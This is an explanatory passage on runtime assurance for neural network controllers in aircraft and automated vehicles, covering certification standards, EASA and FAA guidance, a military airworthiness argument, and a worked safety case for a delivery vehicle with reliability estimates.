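Aircraft developers use levels from A to E, with A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Under SAE's ARP4754 guidelines, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent functions both go wrong, the designers can develop one at level A and the other at level C or higher, or both at level B. A guarded network in an aircraft would therefore still need at least level C, whereas one in a car could be QM.

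ASTM F3269 is a standard practice written specifically for runtime assurance. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the two versions the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks.

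The practice calls the guarded part the complex function. It is surrounded by a program that checks the inputs, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These surrounding parts must meet the assurance level required for the hazard, while the complex function may have less assurance than it would need without them. For an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace, the position sensor, the boundary check and the manoeuvre that turns the aircraft back would all need the full level. The aviation authority still has to accept the evidence for each aircraft, so following the practice does not by itself amount to approval.

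### A military argument for a guarded network

The US military judges whether an aircraft is airworthy using the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C, which assume that engineers can verify a controller directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) examines how a neural network behind a barrier-function safety filter could satisfy them. Engineers normally verify properties of the controller and the vehicle to conclude that the aircraft is safe. With a filter, they can reach that conclusion by verifying simpler properties of both, plus the properties of the filter.

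Rowanhill and colleagues analysed two sections of the handbook, on system safety and on computers and software. They found two criteria that a complex network could not practically meet by the usual methods. Criterion 14.3.3 requires engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazards, and 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify all the functions of the computer system. For these two, they replaced direct verification of the network with an argument whose top claim is that the network and filter together are safe even when the network proposes an unsafe command. These are its main supporting claims:

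| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Every network command passes through the filter, on time | Static analysis of the architecture | The published argument leaves out failures and faults, which it assigns to the handbook's standard methods |
| A reliable and fast enough algorithm exists for correcting commands | Published proofs, analysis of computing cost | Engineers have to confirm the timing on the real flight computer |
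| Each safety limit has a correct barrier function | Derivations, expert review, detailed simulations, tables of the largest disturbances | The real aircraft or weather may not match the models |
| The filter can satisfy all the limits at once | Mathematical analysis | A new limit requires a new analysis |

The full argument requires 51 pieces of evidence, although the paper's breakdown by type adds to 55. Proofs and other mathematical analysis make up the largest group, with 11 items, and most of the rest are reviews, requirements analysis and simulation. Engineers know how to produce everything on this demanding list, but they have no comparable list for proving directly that a large network is safe.

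The argument only partly satisfies criterion 14.3.3, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. If the filter keeps aircraft apart, the argument provides no evidence that the network won't let the aircraft run out of fuel. The claim also assumes that the aircraft carries out the filter's commands correctly and that the network and filter control it without interruption. Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design rather than a particular aircraft, and had no time to analyse other important sections of the handbook, including those on systems and control behaviour. They report no approval by an airworthiness authority, and write that regulators and other experts must always review such arguments.

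A related hazard analysis, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), examines the signals between the parts. It considers what happens if the network sends an unsafe command or sends none, for instance because it has run out of time. A filter that corrects commands also needs a rule for when no command arrives. The requirements in the analysis were still at an early research stage.

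### Civil guidance on machine learning

Civil aviation authorities have so far concentrated on how developers build and test learned components. The main European document is a 2024 concept paper by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, on machine learning that assists people or works with them in a team. It does not yet cover more autonomous systems, reinforcement learning or models that keep learning in service. Its central idea is learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the training process and show that the model performs well enough on new data. The paper also uses the operational design domain as a basis for monitoring data during operation.

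*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, compares the European and American approaches. It reports that EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A or B, and that it does not lower a learned component's level simply because the component is part of a larger system. EASA expects additional safety measures when developers cannot fully explain a model's internal logic, and is exploring runtime monitors as a way to show compliance. A guard could therefore help an applicant meet EASA's objectives without reducing the work required on the network.

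EASA is now turning the concept paper into rules. Its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In a 2026 paper on its general approach, EASA writes that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI. For example, an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The reasoning behind a guard is similar, but this example concerns tools, not systems that fly an aircraft.

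The FAA published its AI safety roadmap in 2024. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its seven principles, which include starting with low-risk uses, relying on existing safety processes, and treating fixed models separately from those that keep learning. None of the seven is about runtime monitoring. The FAA works out what evidence it needs through individual projects. One project involved a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA agreed on a way to certify the network at level D, with no relief for being only one part of a larger software system.

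SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. The committee's August 2025 presentation, SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave an earlier target of June 2026. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to level C. The presentation does not mention runtime monitoring. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft's focus on the development process, because the agency wants more evidence about the finished model, including its expected error.

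A network could fall within the standard's level C limit even when the hazard is catastrophic, if a level A guard allows the network behind it to be level C. But the authorities would have to accept that assignment, and their refusal to give relief so far suggests that they would examine it closely. The exclusion of reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle, because developers use it to train many of the controllers that most need a guard. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

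Guards also do not provide all the evidence a certifier needs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural restrictions each met only some of the objectives.

### An assurance argument for the delivery vehicle

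The maker of the delivery vehicle could organise its evidence around one claim: on dry, level streets, at up to 15 m/s, the vehicle does not drive into a stationary obstacle ahead. Six supporting claims are needed:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards covered:** braking within the stopping distance prevents these collisions | Hazard analysis, accident records, a stated minimum obstacle size | An obstacle that the analysis left out, such as a load hanging from a crane |
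| **Guard correct:** the guard detects each obstacle and brakes in time | Proof of the program, radar tests with many materials and shapes, timing measurements | A van that the radar misses, or a check that finishes late |
| **Fallback available:** the brakes always deliver at least 6 m/s² | Tests with a full load and worn tyres, a brake check before each trip, a separate power supply | An overloaded vehicle, or brake wear between inspections |
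| **No bypass:** the network cannot reach the motor or brakes except through the guard | Wiring inspection, tests with deliberate faults | A maintenance connection that lets the network's computer send commands directly |
| **Operating conditions enforced:** the vehicle drives only where the other claims hold | A map of permitted streets, a speed limiter, tests of the wet-road detector | An outdated map, or a wet road that the detector reports as dry |
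| **Guard's own hazards controlled:** needless braking is rare and rarely causes harm | Trips in which the guard records its decisions without braking, data on following traffic | A new street with many manhole covers, or faster traffic behind |

A defect in any one of these six claims can defeat the argument, so at worst, the assessors' doubts about them add up. If they have 0.1% doubt about each claim, their total doubt could be as high as 0.6%.

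The claim about operating conditions is often hard to support. The National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather. The system could check its location by satellite navigation, but it might need learned computer vision to detect fog or rain, and learned computer vision makes mistakes. The National Academies also note that new kinds of objects will appear even within the intended conditions, and that programs for recognising novelty will miss some of them.

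Suppose the roads are wet 10% of the time, and the delivery vehicle's detector misses 1% of wet roads. For 0.1% of the driving time, the guard then relies on braking that the road may not allow. If the network needs the guard once in 10,000 hours, whatever the weather, it will do so on an undetected wet road about once in ten million hours. If the network makes dangerous mistakes ten times as often on wet roads, this rises to about once in a million hours. The safety argument for the guard therefore depends partly on how the network behaves.

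### Does the learned part still need its own assurance?

Hobbs and colleagues argue that runtime assurance removes the need to design the main controller to traditional safety standards, which may not suit it. But they add that a guard is meant to increase confidence in safety, and that developers still need some confidence in the main controller.

Christensen and colleagues used neural networks to compress large tables of advice for avoiding aircraft collisions. They compared each network with the original table at every point and stored the correct answer wherever the network was wrong. The system checks these corrections before it uses the network, so its answers match the table at every point without relying on the network to be right. The best networks were right on at least 97% of the data, but even a poor network could be made safe with more corrections.

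This method works because a complete table of correct answers already exists, but nobody has such a table for driving through a city. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, and the researchers used simplified, open-source versions of a real collision-avoidance system.

When the guard is less complete, the number of times the network needs it matters a great deal. Suppose the delivery vehicle's guard fails on one demand in 100,000, and one emergency stop in 10,000 causes a crash from behind:

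| How often the network needs the guard | Collisions that the guard fails to prevent | Crashes caused by emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in a billion hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in a million hours |
| Ten times an hour | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |

The guard is the same in every row. With the worst network, the vehicle crashes far too often, even though every stop was necessary. IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 developed from, accounts for the demand rate. If a safety function has to act more than once a year, engineers must state its reliability in failures per hour instead of failures per demand.

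Hazards the guard does not cover are an even stronger reason to assess the network. The braking program cannot recognise a red light, so the network alone must meet the requirement to stop at one. If the hazard analysis rates that requirement ASIL D, the network needs ASIL D, even if it received a lower level for stationary obstacles. Under ISO 26262, an element must meet the highest level among its requirements, unless the engineers can separate its functions so that one cannot disturb another. One unguarded hazard can therefore cancel the benefit of the split. The maker could avoid this by keeping the vehicle on streets without traffic lights, or by using lights that transmit their state by radio to a conventional guard.

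The maker still needs evidence about how the network handles hazards that the guard covers, but much less than if the network worked alone. To show with 95% confidence that the network needs the guard no more than once in 10,000 hours, the maker needs 30,000 hours of driving in which the guard never has to intervene. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would finish in three days, so the maker could repeat the test after each retraining. Without a guard, the same fleet would need more than 800 years to show a rate of no more than one collision in a billion hours.
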